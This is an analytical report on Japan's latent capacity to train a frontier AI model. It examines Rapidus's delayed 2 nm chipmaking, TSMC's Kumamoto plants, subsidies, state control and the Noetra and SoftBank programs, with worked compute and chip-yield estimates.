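# Japan's latent frontier AI capacity: Rapidus, public computing programs and SoftBank's capital

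## What would Japan need to train a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its day, and frontier training uses about as much computation as those leading models did. The United States and China account for nearly all of that computation, according to writer Dror Poleg's chart of data from the research group Epoch AI. Japan trains no frontier model, but its government and companies fund several things that frontier training needs. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) backs a new chipmaker, Rapidus, and subsidises domestic model builders. It also funds Noetra, a company owned by SoftBank, Sony, NEC, Honda and 40 other firms that aims to build a Japanese foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to particular uses). SoftBank, a technology investor, separately owns about 13% of OpenAI.

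What would let Japan start frontier training quickly if it held back for some years, under an international agreement or by choice, and then changed course?

What Japan would need to train a frontier AI model depends on its latent capacity, which is the ability to build something it has not yet built, within a known time, from assets it already holds. Almost any rich country could train a frontier model eventually, so the time has to be one that an observer can estimate. The assets also have to be in place, not just on order. According to *繞著地球看AI-從AI消費國到AI生產國* (張, 2026), Noetra plans to buy 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, start construction in April 2027 and begin operations in June 2028. As of December 2026, that is a plan to acquire capacity. It becomes latent capacity when the machines are running in Japan and someone in Japan can decide what they run. For any Japanese asset, then, it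 matters what the asset supplies, when, and who controls it.

The idea of latent capacity comes from nuclear policy, where Japan is a standard example. Its civil nuclear industry could support a weapons program, but Japan has not used it for one. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counts Japan among the states that enrich uranium and are "nuclear latent" but have no intention of building weapons. IRSEM, a French military research institute, argues that Tokyo cultivates its latency and uses it for diplomatic leverage in the region.

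The nuclear comparison has limits. Japanese companies run Japan's nuclear fuel plants, but Japan buys its AI chips from abroad. The technical requirements also change much faster in AI. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a budget that pays for a frontier run in one year covers about 40% of one the next year.

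### Japan's starting position

No Japanese developer has been at the frontier of general AI models, so Japan would be reaching it for the first time. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the top places and no Japanese model among the leaders. The highest score was 65, compared with 46 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 14 for South Korea's Solar Pro 4.

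Earlier years look the same. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many capability tests, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Japan does not appear on the report's chart of these counts, but this is weak evidence on its own because the chart covers only selected places.

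Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) wrote in its January 2026 AI Basic Plan that the country lagged behind the major economies, and even some smaller ones, in AI investment and development, and was falling further behind each year.

Japanese companies do build models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) listed Preferred Networks' PLaMo, which has versions for finance, healthcare and manufacturing, and a Rakuten model aimed mainly at Japanese speakers. It also listed Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Sakana claims that Fugu Ultra can match Anthropic's Mythos, but the system uses American labs' models as interchangeable parts. Building it takes engineering skill, but a different skill from training a large model from scratch. *Japans drag mot USA och Kina* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that Sakana had scheduled work on its own foundation model, Sawara,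 to start in November 2026.

A Japanese developer would probably need more time than a laboratory resuming after a pause, which could go back to its own code, data and staff. The Japanese developer would be attempting a training run of this size for the first time and would have to learn some of the work while doing it.

### The inputs of a training run

A training run needs accelerators, a data center with power, data, skilled people, money, and permission from suppliers and governments.

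An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. This takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and accelerators do many of them at once. Few companies supply accelerators. Nvidia chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

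The accelerators have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them in one data center or in a few with very fast links between them. Each site must deliver steady power for months. Power can be the slowest input to add. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put the planning time for new power stations at three to five years.

General models are trained mostly on text, along with code, images and other material. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of the raw text is on the public internet, where a Japanese developer can collect it as others do, so the harder part is selecting and cleaning it. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieved comparable results on several benchmarks through careful data curation. Developers can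 also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This costs less, but the developer needs access to the stronger model, and its owner may object. Axios reported that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude.

Training a frontier model requires skilled people to choose its design, prepare the data, and keep thousands of machines working together when some fail. Staff and accelerator chips were the two largest expenses for the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied, including GPT-4. Hiring skilled staff in large numbers is harder than buying chips in large numbers. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* describes a wide gap between Japan and the major countries in both investment and the depth of AI talent.

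Money can buy most of the other inputs, but some take longer to get than others. A government can approve a subsidy in one budget, while the chips may take a year or more to arrive and an experienced team may take longer still. Japan's public commitment is substantial. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) puts the investment in Noetra's model at about US$6 billion. Private investment is weaker. Daiwa Institute of Research's *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) interprets the government's plan as suggesting that Japan may still lack the conditions to keep developing competitive models, given the uneven spread of large GPU clusters and the gap in private investment.

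Japan would also need permission, which is easy to overlook until someone withdraws it. Nvidia decides which customers to serve first. *Sovereign AI After Fugu*, from the Institute of Geoeconomics, notes that the US government can restrict exports of advanced chips and that a country without them may struggle to train the most capable systems. Washington has also intervened over finished models. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US government directive, according to ProPakistani. That directive concerned the use of models, not chip sales, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a Japanese order for accelerators, but it does show that an American company will cut off a product when its government tells it to. If Japan joined an agreement to forgo frontier training, it would also need the other parties' permission to train a frontier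 model.

### How much computation a cluster can deliver

Developers and analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Four quantities determine it:

training FLOP = number of accelerators × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's maximum speed according to its maker. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

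Take an invented cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest training runs have grown since.

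A country short of chips could train for longer. By the same formula, half as many accelerators can do the same work in 200 days. But a two-year run will produce a model that competitors passed long before, unless they have stopped advancing too. Better engineering also helps. In the invented cluster, raising utilisation from 30% to 50% lifts the total from 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with no new hardware, which is one reason experienced staff are so valuable.

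A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Its peak speed in the shortest format can be several times its peak speed in the format a developer uses for training, and announcements of new supercomputers often quote the highest figure. The peak speeds of two machines are comparable only when they refer to the same format.

A similar calculation gives the power required. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator with roughly the peak speed in the example, is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in a modern data center. For 100,000 H100s, the computers draw about 127 megawatts, or 0.13 IT gigawatts (an IT gigawatt is a billion watts available to the computers, excluding cooling), and the whole site draws about 138 megawatts.

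### From wafer to cluster

Accelerators begin as wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm wide. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, manufactures it. The foundry builds the circuits on the wafer layer by layer, which takes months. A process node, such as 3 nm or 2 nm, is a generation of manufacturing technology. A smaller number means a newer generation, which fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy for each operation.

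Some chips on every wafer are defective, and the yield is the share that work. Yield largely determines whether a new plant is useful. If a wafer holds 60 large processor chips and half of them work, making 100,000 single-chip accelerators takes about 3,300 wafers. At a yield of 10%, it takes almost 17,000.

To become an accelerator, a working processor chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Specialised memory makers produce HBM on their own lines. Another factory then joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI examined the limits on chip production and found that packaging and HBM were the constraints on expansion. A country with an excellent wafer plant could therefore still have no accelerators.

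After packaging, manufacturers mount the accelerators in servers. A common type of H100 server holds eight. Engineers install the servers in a data center and connect them with fast network links to form a cluster that can train a model.

### What the Japanese elements supply

Japan's assets contribute to different stages of this chain, and some of them are located abroad or belong to foreign companies. Japan also needs permission from foreign suppliers and governments, which none of these assets provides.

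| Element | What it is | Input it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidus | A Japanese foundry with a plant for 2 nm chips | Processor chips on wafers, an early step towards accelerators |
| TSMC's Kumamoto plants | The Taiwanese foundry's factories in southern Japan | Chip manufacturing on Japanese soil, under a foreign company's control |
| ABCI and other public supercomputers | Publicly funded machines; ABCI belongs to the national institute AIST and is open to Japanese companies and researchers | Time on accelerators, in data centers that already have power |
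| GENIAC | METI's program of subsidies for Japanese builders of AI models | Money for computing time, and through it practice for skilled people |
| Noetra | The state-backed company founded in 2026 to build a Japanese foundation model | Money, a development team and, from 2028 on current plans, accelerators |
| SoftBank | A Japanese investor with a stake in OpenAI and data center projects in the United States | Money, and data centers with power on American soil |

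## Could Rapidus make AI chips for Japan?

Rapidus plans to make its 2 nm chips in Chitose, Hokkaido. It has made working transistors there but has not begun commercial production. In December 2026 it postponed its chips for AI data centers, the kind that matter for frontier training, to fiscal 2028 (April 2028 to March 2029) or later.

### A new company with an IBM process

Eight companies founded Rapidus in 2022: Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, the memory maker Kioxia and the bank MUFG. No Japanese company was making leading-edge processors at the time. Japan's share of the world semiconductor market had fallen from about 50% in the 1980s to less than 10%, according to *Analysis-Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026).

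Rapidus is building on a 2 nm process that IBM announced in 2021. The two companies agreed in December 2022 to develop it together. According to the Government of Japan (2024), IBM developed the 2 nm chip and Rapidus will mass-produce it. A process is a recipe of many hundreds of steps, with the materials, temperatures and timings for each. IBM had shown in a research laboratory that its recipe could produce transistors, but it has left Rapidus the separate job of producing chips by the million with few failures.

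Most of the transfer happened through engineers. Rapidus sent more than 150 of them to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024, and about 80 later returned to Chitose to install and tune the process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. Rapidus also joined a research program at imec, a Belgian chip institute, which gives it access to imec's pilot line.

Rapidus therefore depends on an American licence as well as on Japanese money. If IBM or the US government objected to something Rapidus was making in Chitose, the company might lose its legal right to use the process, though the engineers' knowledge would stay in Japan.

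### How the transistor and the production line work

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel, and a voltage on the neighboring gate turns the current on or off. As engineers shrink the channel, the gate controls it less well, and current leaks through when the switch should be off. In previous generations of leading chips, engineers limited this leakage by standing the channel up as a thin fin and covering three of its sides with the gate. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* argues that fins cannot shrink any further.

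Rapidus' 2 nm transistor has a gate-all-around design. The channel is a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet, so it can shut off the current more completely. To build the transistor, the plant lays down alternating layers of silicon and a second material, etches away the second material, and fills the gaps with gate material. The gaps are a few nanometres high, and the etching must not damage the sheets.

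Every leading chipmaker had to learn this design at around the same time, and SemiAnalysis suggested that the change could give a new entrant such as Rapidus a chance to compete. But Samsung and TSMC were ahead of Rapidus in mass-producing 2 nm chips, which both began doing in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

Rapidus hopes to catch up by making chips faster. Most plants process wafers in batches at some steps, but Rapidus processes them one at a time at every step. It collects data on each wafer and feeds the data into AI models that help engineers adjust the process. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company promises to finish a wafer in 50 days, compared with a typical 120, and urgent orders in 15.

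Nobody can check those promises until the plant is running commercially, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Engineers who change a step can't see whether the chips improved until the wafer is finished. If a wafer takes 120 days, a team can run about three rounds of experiments a year, each building on the last, compared with about seven if it takes 50 days. A new company with a low yield needs those extra rounds more than an established one does.

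Batch tools process more wafers an hour than single-wafer tools, so a single-wafer plant needs more equipment for the same output. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, a summary of the company's business plan, presents single-wafer processing as an efficient way to make many different products. That suits customers who want small numbers of custom chips, but it would help less if Japan suddenly wanted several hundred thousand identical accelerators.

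### From first exposure to the December 2026 delay

Rapidus built its factory quickly, breaking ground in September 2023 and completing the clean room in 2024. In December 2024 the Dutch company ASML delivered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns on the wafer. It was the first machine of its class that a chipmaker had installed in Japan. Rapidus made its first exposure with it on April 1, 2025, and started its pilot line the same month.

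Rapidus had working transistors by July 10, 12 days after the first batch of test wafers entered the line in June, according to Converge Digest (2025). Rapidus (2025) announced the result on July 18. The result showed that the machines worked and that the IBM process still worked after its transfer from New York, but not that Rapidus could make a processor, in which billions of transistors have to work together.

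Customers cannot design chips for a plant without a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describes how the plant's transistors behave and which shapes it can print. Rapidus released an early version of its kit for evaluation in December 2025, by which time the company had over 1,000 regular employees. METI's progress report *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* judged in April 2026 that research and development was going smoothly and according to plan. Rapidus finished building the plant by August, according to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*.

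The problem that became public in November concerned SRAM, the memory inside a processor that holds the data it is working on. An SRAM cell stores one bit and usually consists of six transistors. A large processor contains hundreds of millions of these cells, packed as tightly as the process allows, so small differences between transistors that would not matter elsewhere can make a cell fail. *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (AiSeek, 2026), a digest of press reports, cited people familiar with the work who said that Rapidus had not yet made functioning SRAM cells, although its schedule required them by the summer. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) likewise reported that the transistors worked but the memory cells did not.

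Those reports rely on unnamed sources. Rapidus replied, without denying them, that it was keeping to its schedule and that its research details were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). Part of the schedule slipped three weeks later.

Rapidus had intended to start mass production of all its 2 nm chips between October 2027 and March 2028. It had planned to release two design kits in the year ending March 2027, a standard one for chips in cars and robots and a high-performance one for AI data centers. On December 3, 2026, it said that some chips would still enter production by March 2028 but others would wait until the year ending March 2029 or later. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), citing the Japanese business daily Nikkei, reports that the standard kit is due in early 2027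 and the high-performance kit around 2028. Rapidus will probably make the standard chips only in small volumes at first.

Rapidus blamed the delay on chip designers' technical requirements, which its spokesperson told Reuters were rising as AI advanced at astonishing speed, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). This is plausible, and releasing easier products first is normal practice, including at TSMC. But Nikkei also reported problems with stable production and a clear lag in improving the memory cells, according to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). That fits the November reports, so customers' demands are probably only part of the explanation. These problems are also a reason to treat the new dates with caution, especially since chief executive Atsuyoshi Koike had said as recently as October that preparations for mass production were on schedule.

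Accelerators may come later than even the new date. A designer can start a large processor with the evaluation kit but needs the finished kit to complete it, which often takes a year or more. If the high-performance kit arrives in 2028, a customer that waits for it would probably not have accelerators in volume before 2029 or 2030. TSMC will have been selling 2 nm chips for about four years by then.

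A 2 nm chip from Rapidus could still be useful to Japan if it arrived late. Nvidia's H100, which developers have used to train many large models, is made on an older TSMC process. If Japan could not import accelerators, it would gain a good deal from making chips better than the H100 at home, even if American laboratories were already using newer ones.

### Who pays and who controls the company

The Japanese state has paid for nearly everything so far. By June 2026 it had given Rapidus ¥2.6 trillion, according to a figure from the broadcaster NHK cited in TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Other published totals differ mainly in what they include. METI's plan lists about ¥1.7 trillion of research funding up to fiscal 2025 and ¥630 billion for fiscal 2026. Adding the state's share purchases of ¥100 billion and ¥150 billion gives ¥2.58 trillion. A further ¥300 billion of research funding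 planned for fiscal 2027 would bring the total to about ¥2.9 trillion, which is Tom's Hardware's figure for planned support. The $15 billion in Okasaka and Nussey's title is about ¥2.4 trillion at the June 2026 exchange rate, so it probably covers the research funding without the shares.

Private companies have been more cautious. In February 2026, 32 of them invested ¥167.6 billion, more than the ¥130 billion METI had expected. They included Canon, Fujitsu, NTT, SoftBank and Sony, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). The 32 also include the state-owned Development Bank of Japan, so the total slightly overstates private investment. Based on Evertiq's totals, Rapidus had only about ¥7 billion of paid-in capital before that round, over three years after its founding.

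Rapidus still needs much more money. METI's plan puts the cost of 2 nm production at a little over ¥4 trillion, with ¥2.6 trillion for research and development, which state research funding covers, and ¥1.6 trillion for the factory. Rapidus can put the roughly ¥420 billion it has raised by selling shares towards the factory, which leaves about ¥1.2 trillion to find. An estimate in Tom's Hardware puts the cost of stable 2 nm production at ¥5 trillion, which would widen the gap to close to ¥2 trillion. The next generation, 1.4 nm, would cost at least ¥3 trillion more.

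Rapidus plans to raise a total of about ¥1 trillion in private share capital, then borrow over ¥2 trillion from private lenders with government guarantees. It hopes for positive operating cash flow around fiscal 2029 and a stock market listing around fiscal 2031. The December delay puts both at risk, because the large orders will probably be for the high-performance chips that Rapidus has postponed. The government seems willing to wait for now. Economy minister Ryosei Akazawa said in October that the government was ready to support Rapidus until the company could support itself, according to Faisal.

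The state has less control over Rapidus than its spending suggests, at least in ordinary times. It invested ¥250 billion of the company's ¥425 billion in capital, or 59%, but most of its shares carry no votes. METI's rule caps the state's voting share at one percentage point above that of the largest private shareholder. In July 2026 that gave it about 11.5% of the votes. METI says it wants managers to be able to decide quickly, and does not want politics and diplomacy to put off customers and lenders.

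The government has two further powers besides this small vote. A "golden share" lets it veto major decisions, such as dissolving the company or changing its articles, and, according to Tom's Hardware, share transfers and technology partnerships. The government can also convert its non-voting shares into voting ones if the company is in serious difficulty and talks with its managers fail. METI aims to reach two-thirds of the votes, the threshold for special resolutions, or get as close as possible. As of July 2026, NEDO, a state research agency, also owned the buildings and equipment and leased them to Rapidus.

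The government designed these powers to protect its investment and keep the technology under trusted control. A veto can stop Rapidus from selling itself to a foreign buyer, but it cannot make Rapidus turn its production lines over to a national AI project. The conversion clause could, but only if the company were in trouble, and Rapidus might be doing well when Japan decided to start frontier training. Still, as the largest shareholder, main funder and landlord, the government would probably get Rapidus to cooperate by asking or by placing an order.

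### Who will buy the chips?

By April 2026 Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies and had given rough price estimates to about ten, according to METI. Those publicly named include IBM and Tenstorrent, a Canadian chip designer. Fujitsu has been considering Rapidus' later 1.4 nm process for a processor in the successor to Fugaku, Japan's best-known supercomputer. A year earlier, Koike said Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft were among the companies in discussions, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*.

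According to Tom's Hardware, none of the companies in talks with Rapidus had signed an agreement for volume production by July 2026. Rapidus's existing agreements are for joint design work. In 2023 Tenstorrent agreed to help develop an "edge" AI accelerator, meaning one that runs models inside devices. In 2024 Rapidus signed a memorandum with Esperanto Technologies, which designs chips for running trained models. Neither project is for the accelerators used in training clusters.

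In October 2026 Rapidus announced 17 partners, including the American design software company Synopsys and India's Infosys. The partners are not buyers, but they will help customers design chips for Rapidus' process, which many potential customers have never worked with. Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital told Okasaka and Nussey that the announcement was "not yet evidence of commercial traction". When Rapidus explained its delay in December, its spokesperson still called chip designers potential customers, and no volume order had become public.

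Koike thinks demand will solve the problem. "One or two companies are nowhere near enough" to supply the world with leading-edge chips, he told Okasaka and Nussey. METI's plan includes Rapidus's own forecast, based on industry data, that supply of 2 nm chips will fall 10–30% short of demand in 2030. METI adds that several other sources expect a similar gap. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects TSMC to keep most of the market, but he thinks the remaining 20% includes many customers who cannot get capacity from TSMC because their orders are small or low priority.

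A shortage may not be enough to win Rapidus customers. An executive at one potential customer, which already uses TSMC, told Okasaka and Nussey that the company has to be careful because it could not go back to TSMC if it moved to Rapidus and the chips failed. A chip design is specific to one foundry's process, so a company that switches foundries has to redo much of the work. Kazuyoshi Saito of IwaiCosmo Securities doubted that Rapidus could manufacture reliably, saying that running a plant around the clock at a steady yield is extremely difficult and that even Samsung has struggled.

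The doubters have the stronger argument for now. A shortage gives companies a reason to want another supplier, but a supplier with no working memory cells does not relieve it. Koike's case would become much stronger if Rapidus published a good yield. Meanwhile, the company is trying to make it easier for customers to consider switching. Futurum describes a planned tool that would predict the speed, size and power use of a customer's existing 7, 5 or 4 nm design if it were made at Rapidus, before the customer commits to a full redesign.

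The Japanese government could order chips itself, and for national purposes it might pay a price that no company would. The government would need a chip design, and the plant would need a reasonable yield by then.

### How many accelerators could Chitose make?

Rapidus plans to start at about 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. The number of AI accelerators those wafers would yield depends on the size of each chip and the number of defects.

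Take a processor chip, or die, with an area of 800 mm². This is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and Nvidia's recent accelerators join two dies of about this size. A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 88 such dies if none of it went to waste. But the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so some of the edge is lost. A standard approximation, with wafer diameter d and die area A, is:

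dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A) ≈ 88 − 24 ≈ 65

If defects fall at random across the wafer and a single one ruins a die, the yield is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Each die has an area of 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², roughly what a good mature process achieves, the yield is exp(−0.8), or 45%, so about 29 of the 65 dies on a wafer work. At 0.5 defects per cm², the yield is exp(−4), or 1.8%, and only about one die works. With two dies in each accelerator, 1,000 wafers make about 14,600 accelerators at the lower defect density and about 600 at the higher one.

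Rapidus has not published its defect density or yield. METI's reviewers heard how the company plans to raise its yield but left the details out of the published plan to protect Rapidus's competitive position. The table therefore applies a range of defect densities to the planned capacity and assumes that every wafer is used for accelerators.

| Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Accelerators a month at 6,000 wafers | Accelerators a month at 25,000 wafers |
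|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 29 | 88,000 | 365,000 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 13 | 39,000 | 164,000 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 6 | 18,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.2 | 3,600 | 15,000 |

Even Rapidus's small initial plant would be a major national asset if its wafers had few defects. It could make the processor dies for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in five weeks, and those for the 27,500 chips Noetra plans to buy in about ten days. At 0.5 defects per cm², the dies for the 100,000-accelerator cluster would take 28 months.

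Expanding the plant from 6,000 to 25,000 wafers a month would multiply its output of accelerators by about four, while cutting the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 would multiply it by about 25. A cut to 0.32 would raise output as much as the whole planned expansion, with no new machines.

Real plants often do better than this simple formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and designers include spare circuits so that a die with a small fault can still be sold. But the formula covers only stray defects. It leaves out dies that are too slow or have unreliable memory cells, which seems to be the kind of problem Rapidus has now.

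Designers can also make the dies smaller. At 0.5 defects per cm², a 200 mm² die has a yield of 37%, and a wafer holds about 306 of them, so about 113 would work. If eight of these small dies replaced the two large ones, each wafer would supply about 14 accelerators instead of 0.6. The drawbacks are more complicated packaging and slower connections between the parts. A plant with many defects can still have a business making small chips, since a 100 mm² chip would have a yield of 61% on the same line. Rapidus could therefore be shipping chips for cars and robots in 2028 and still be unable to make a large AI processor at a sensible cost.

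Engineers reduce defects by running wafers, finding out what went wrong and changing the process, and they have fewer wafers to learn from if the plant has no orders. If the government wanted accelerators from Chitose, it could fund a second clean room in one or two budgets, but money could not replace the two years of production needed to make the first one work well, or supply a finished accelerator design for Rapidus' process. Commercial orders in 2028 and 2029 therefore matter even if the government only wants the capacity in reserve.

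## What do TSMC's Kumamoto plants add?

TSMC already makes advanced chips in volume, which Rapidus is still learning to do. It has made 3 nm chips in Taiwan for years and plans to make them in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, from December 2028. A 3 nm process is good enough for powerful AI accelerators. The difficulty for Japan is that TSMC and its customers decide what the plants make.

### JASM and its first plant

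TSMC operates in Kumamoto through a subsidiary, Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), founded in December 2021. According to METI, TSMC owns about 86.5% of JASM, Sony's chip division 6%, the car-parts maker Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%. The Japanese companies' combined 13.5% is far below the third of the votes needed to block a special resolution. They used to hold more, and in 2022 Denso alone had over 10%. JASM's chief executive is a TSMC vice-president, according to its company profile.

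The first plant began mass production in late 2024. It mainly makes 12–28 nm chips for cars and industry, according to *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (Tseng and Shih, 2026). Before it opened, the most advanced processors made in Japan were at about 40 nm, so even these older generations filled a gap for Japanese manufacturers.

On October 16, 2026, METI approved new plans for both plants. The first will drop its 12–16 nm chips and make 45,000 wafers a month at 22–28 nm, as Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) reported. TSMC originally announced the same volume and nodes in 2021, according to Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy*, an opinion piece from Taipei.

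| | Earlier approved plan | Plan approved in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First plant | 55,000 wafers a month at 12–28 nm | 45,000 wafers a month at 22–28 nm |
| Second plant | 48,000 wafers a month at 6 and 12 nm | 6,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, as a first phase |
| Start of second plant | October to December 2027 | December 2028 |

Chips at 22–28 nm are useful in cars, cameras and factory equipment, but an accelerator made at those nodes would use far too much power for frontier training, so only the second plant matters for that purpose.

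### The second plant's move to 3 nm

TSMC, Sony, Denso and Toyota announced the second plant in February 2024. It was to make 6 and 12 nm chips, along with some 40 nm chips that the subsidy did not cover. According to METI's copy of their statement, the companies expected the two plants together to make more than 100,000 wafers a month, but would adjust this to market demand.

On February 5, 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that the company had changed its plans for the second Kumamoto plant, which would now make 3 nm chips. TSMC attributed the change to strong demand from AI. Culpium's sources said orders for car and specialty chips were also weaker than TSMC had expected, and 3 nm work would fill the space. The later cut to the first plant's output fits that account. The change was also fairly practical, because TSMC had already planned to install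 EUV machines for the 6 nm process.

The plant's expected capacity then fell quickly. In February Culpium estimated that the switch could add up to 50,000 wafers a month of 3 nm capacity, close to the old plan's total. On March 31 Taiwan's economics ministry approved a plant with a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month, and in October METI approved 6,000.

The 15,000 and 6,000 figures probably describe different stages of the same project. Taiwan's ministry was deciding whether TSMC could take its 3 nm process to Japan, so TSMC had reason to present the plant it eventually wanted. METI, which was deciding what to subsidise, called the 6,000 wafers a first phase and said TSMC intended to add capacity if Japan provided more support, according to Newtalk. Neither government has publicly reconciled the numbers, so 15,000 is best treated as an ambition. METI attributed the drop from 48,000 to a switch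 to higher-performance chips. A 3 nm wafer goes through more steps and needs more EUV exposures than a 6 nm one, so the same building can process fewer of them.

The cost figures also support this. The old plan would have cost $12.2 billion for 48,000 wafers a month, or about $250,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. Japanese media put the cost of the 3 nm plant at $17 billion, according to Reuters. That is about $1.1 million per wafer of monthly capacity if the plant makes 15,000 wafers a month, and $2.8 million if it makes 6,000. The higher figure seems too high even for a new 3 nm plant, so the $17 billion probably covers the later expansion as well.

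Rapidus plans to start at the same 6,000 wafers a month. At a good yield, that would supply the processor dies for about 88,000 large accelerators a month, so the second plant would have ample capacity for a national cluster if TSMC assigned it to AI chips. Unlike Rapidus, TSMC has already reached a good yield with its process elsewhere, and its engineers can copy what worked.

### The subsidies

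METI agreed to pay up to ¥476 billion towards the first plant and up to ¥732 billion towards the second. Each sum was about 40% of the plant's expected cost at the exchange rates METI was using. The two sums total ¥1.2 trillion, a little under half of what the state had given Rapidus by June 2026.

The ¥732 billion subsidy dates from February 2024, when the second plant was still going to make 6 and 12 nm chips (Rosero, 2026, *TSMC llevará chips de 3 nanómetros a Japón con una millonaria apuesta*), though some reports in 2026 treated it as new money. Japan and TSMC were still discussing extra aid in April 2026. If METI paid the same 40% of a $17 billion plant, the subsidy would be about ¥1.1 trillion at the June 2026 exchange rate, nearly ¥400 billion more than METI had promised.

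METI's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes money for the plant. The ministry asked for a record ¥7.7 trillion in total, with chips, AI and robotics as priorities, according to the Greek business site Sofokleousin (2026). Parliament still has to pass the budget, and the plant's final capacity depends on how much of the money TSMC gets.

The company receives the subsidy in stages. METI certifies a plan, the company applies to NEDO for the grant, and NEDO pays up to half of the eligible costs after the company reports on its work. By the end of fiscal 2025, NEDO had paid out ¥831 billion under seven such plans from TSMC and the memory makers Kioxia and Micron. It had budgeted another ¥1.3 trillion for the following four years. METI therefore has the most influence over TSMC before the second plant is finished, while much of the money is still unpaid.

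### Who decides what the plants make?

TSMC decides how much capacity each customer gets and which plant makes the wafers. Its customers decide who receives the finished chips, so Kumamoto could be running at full capacity for Nvidia while Noetra waited for chips with no priority over Nvidia's other customers.

Japan's subsidy law requires subsidized chipmakers to keep producing for at least ten years, take steps to raise output when chips are scarce, and protect technical information. If a chipmaker breaks these rules, METI can cancel its certification and demand the money back. The rules make it expensive for TSMC to close the plant or leave it idle, but they don't specify whose chips it must make.

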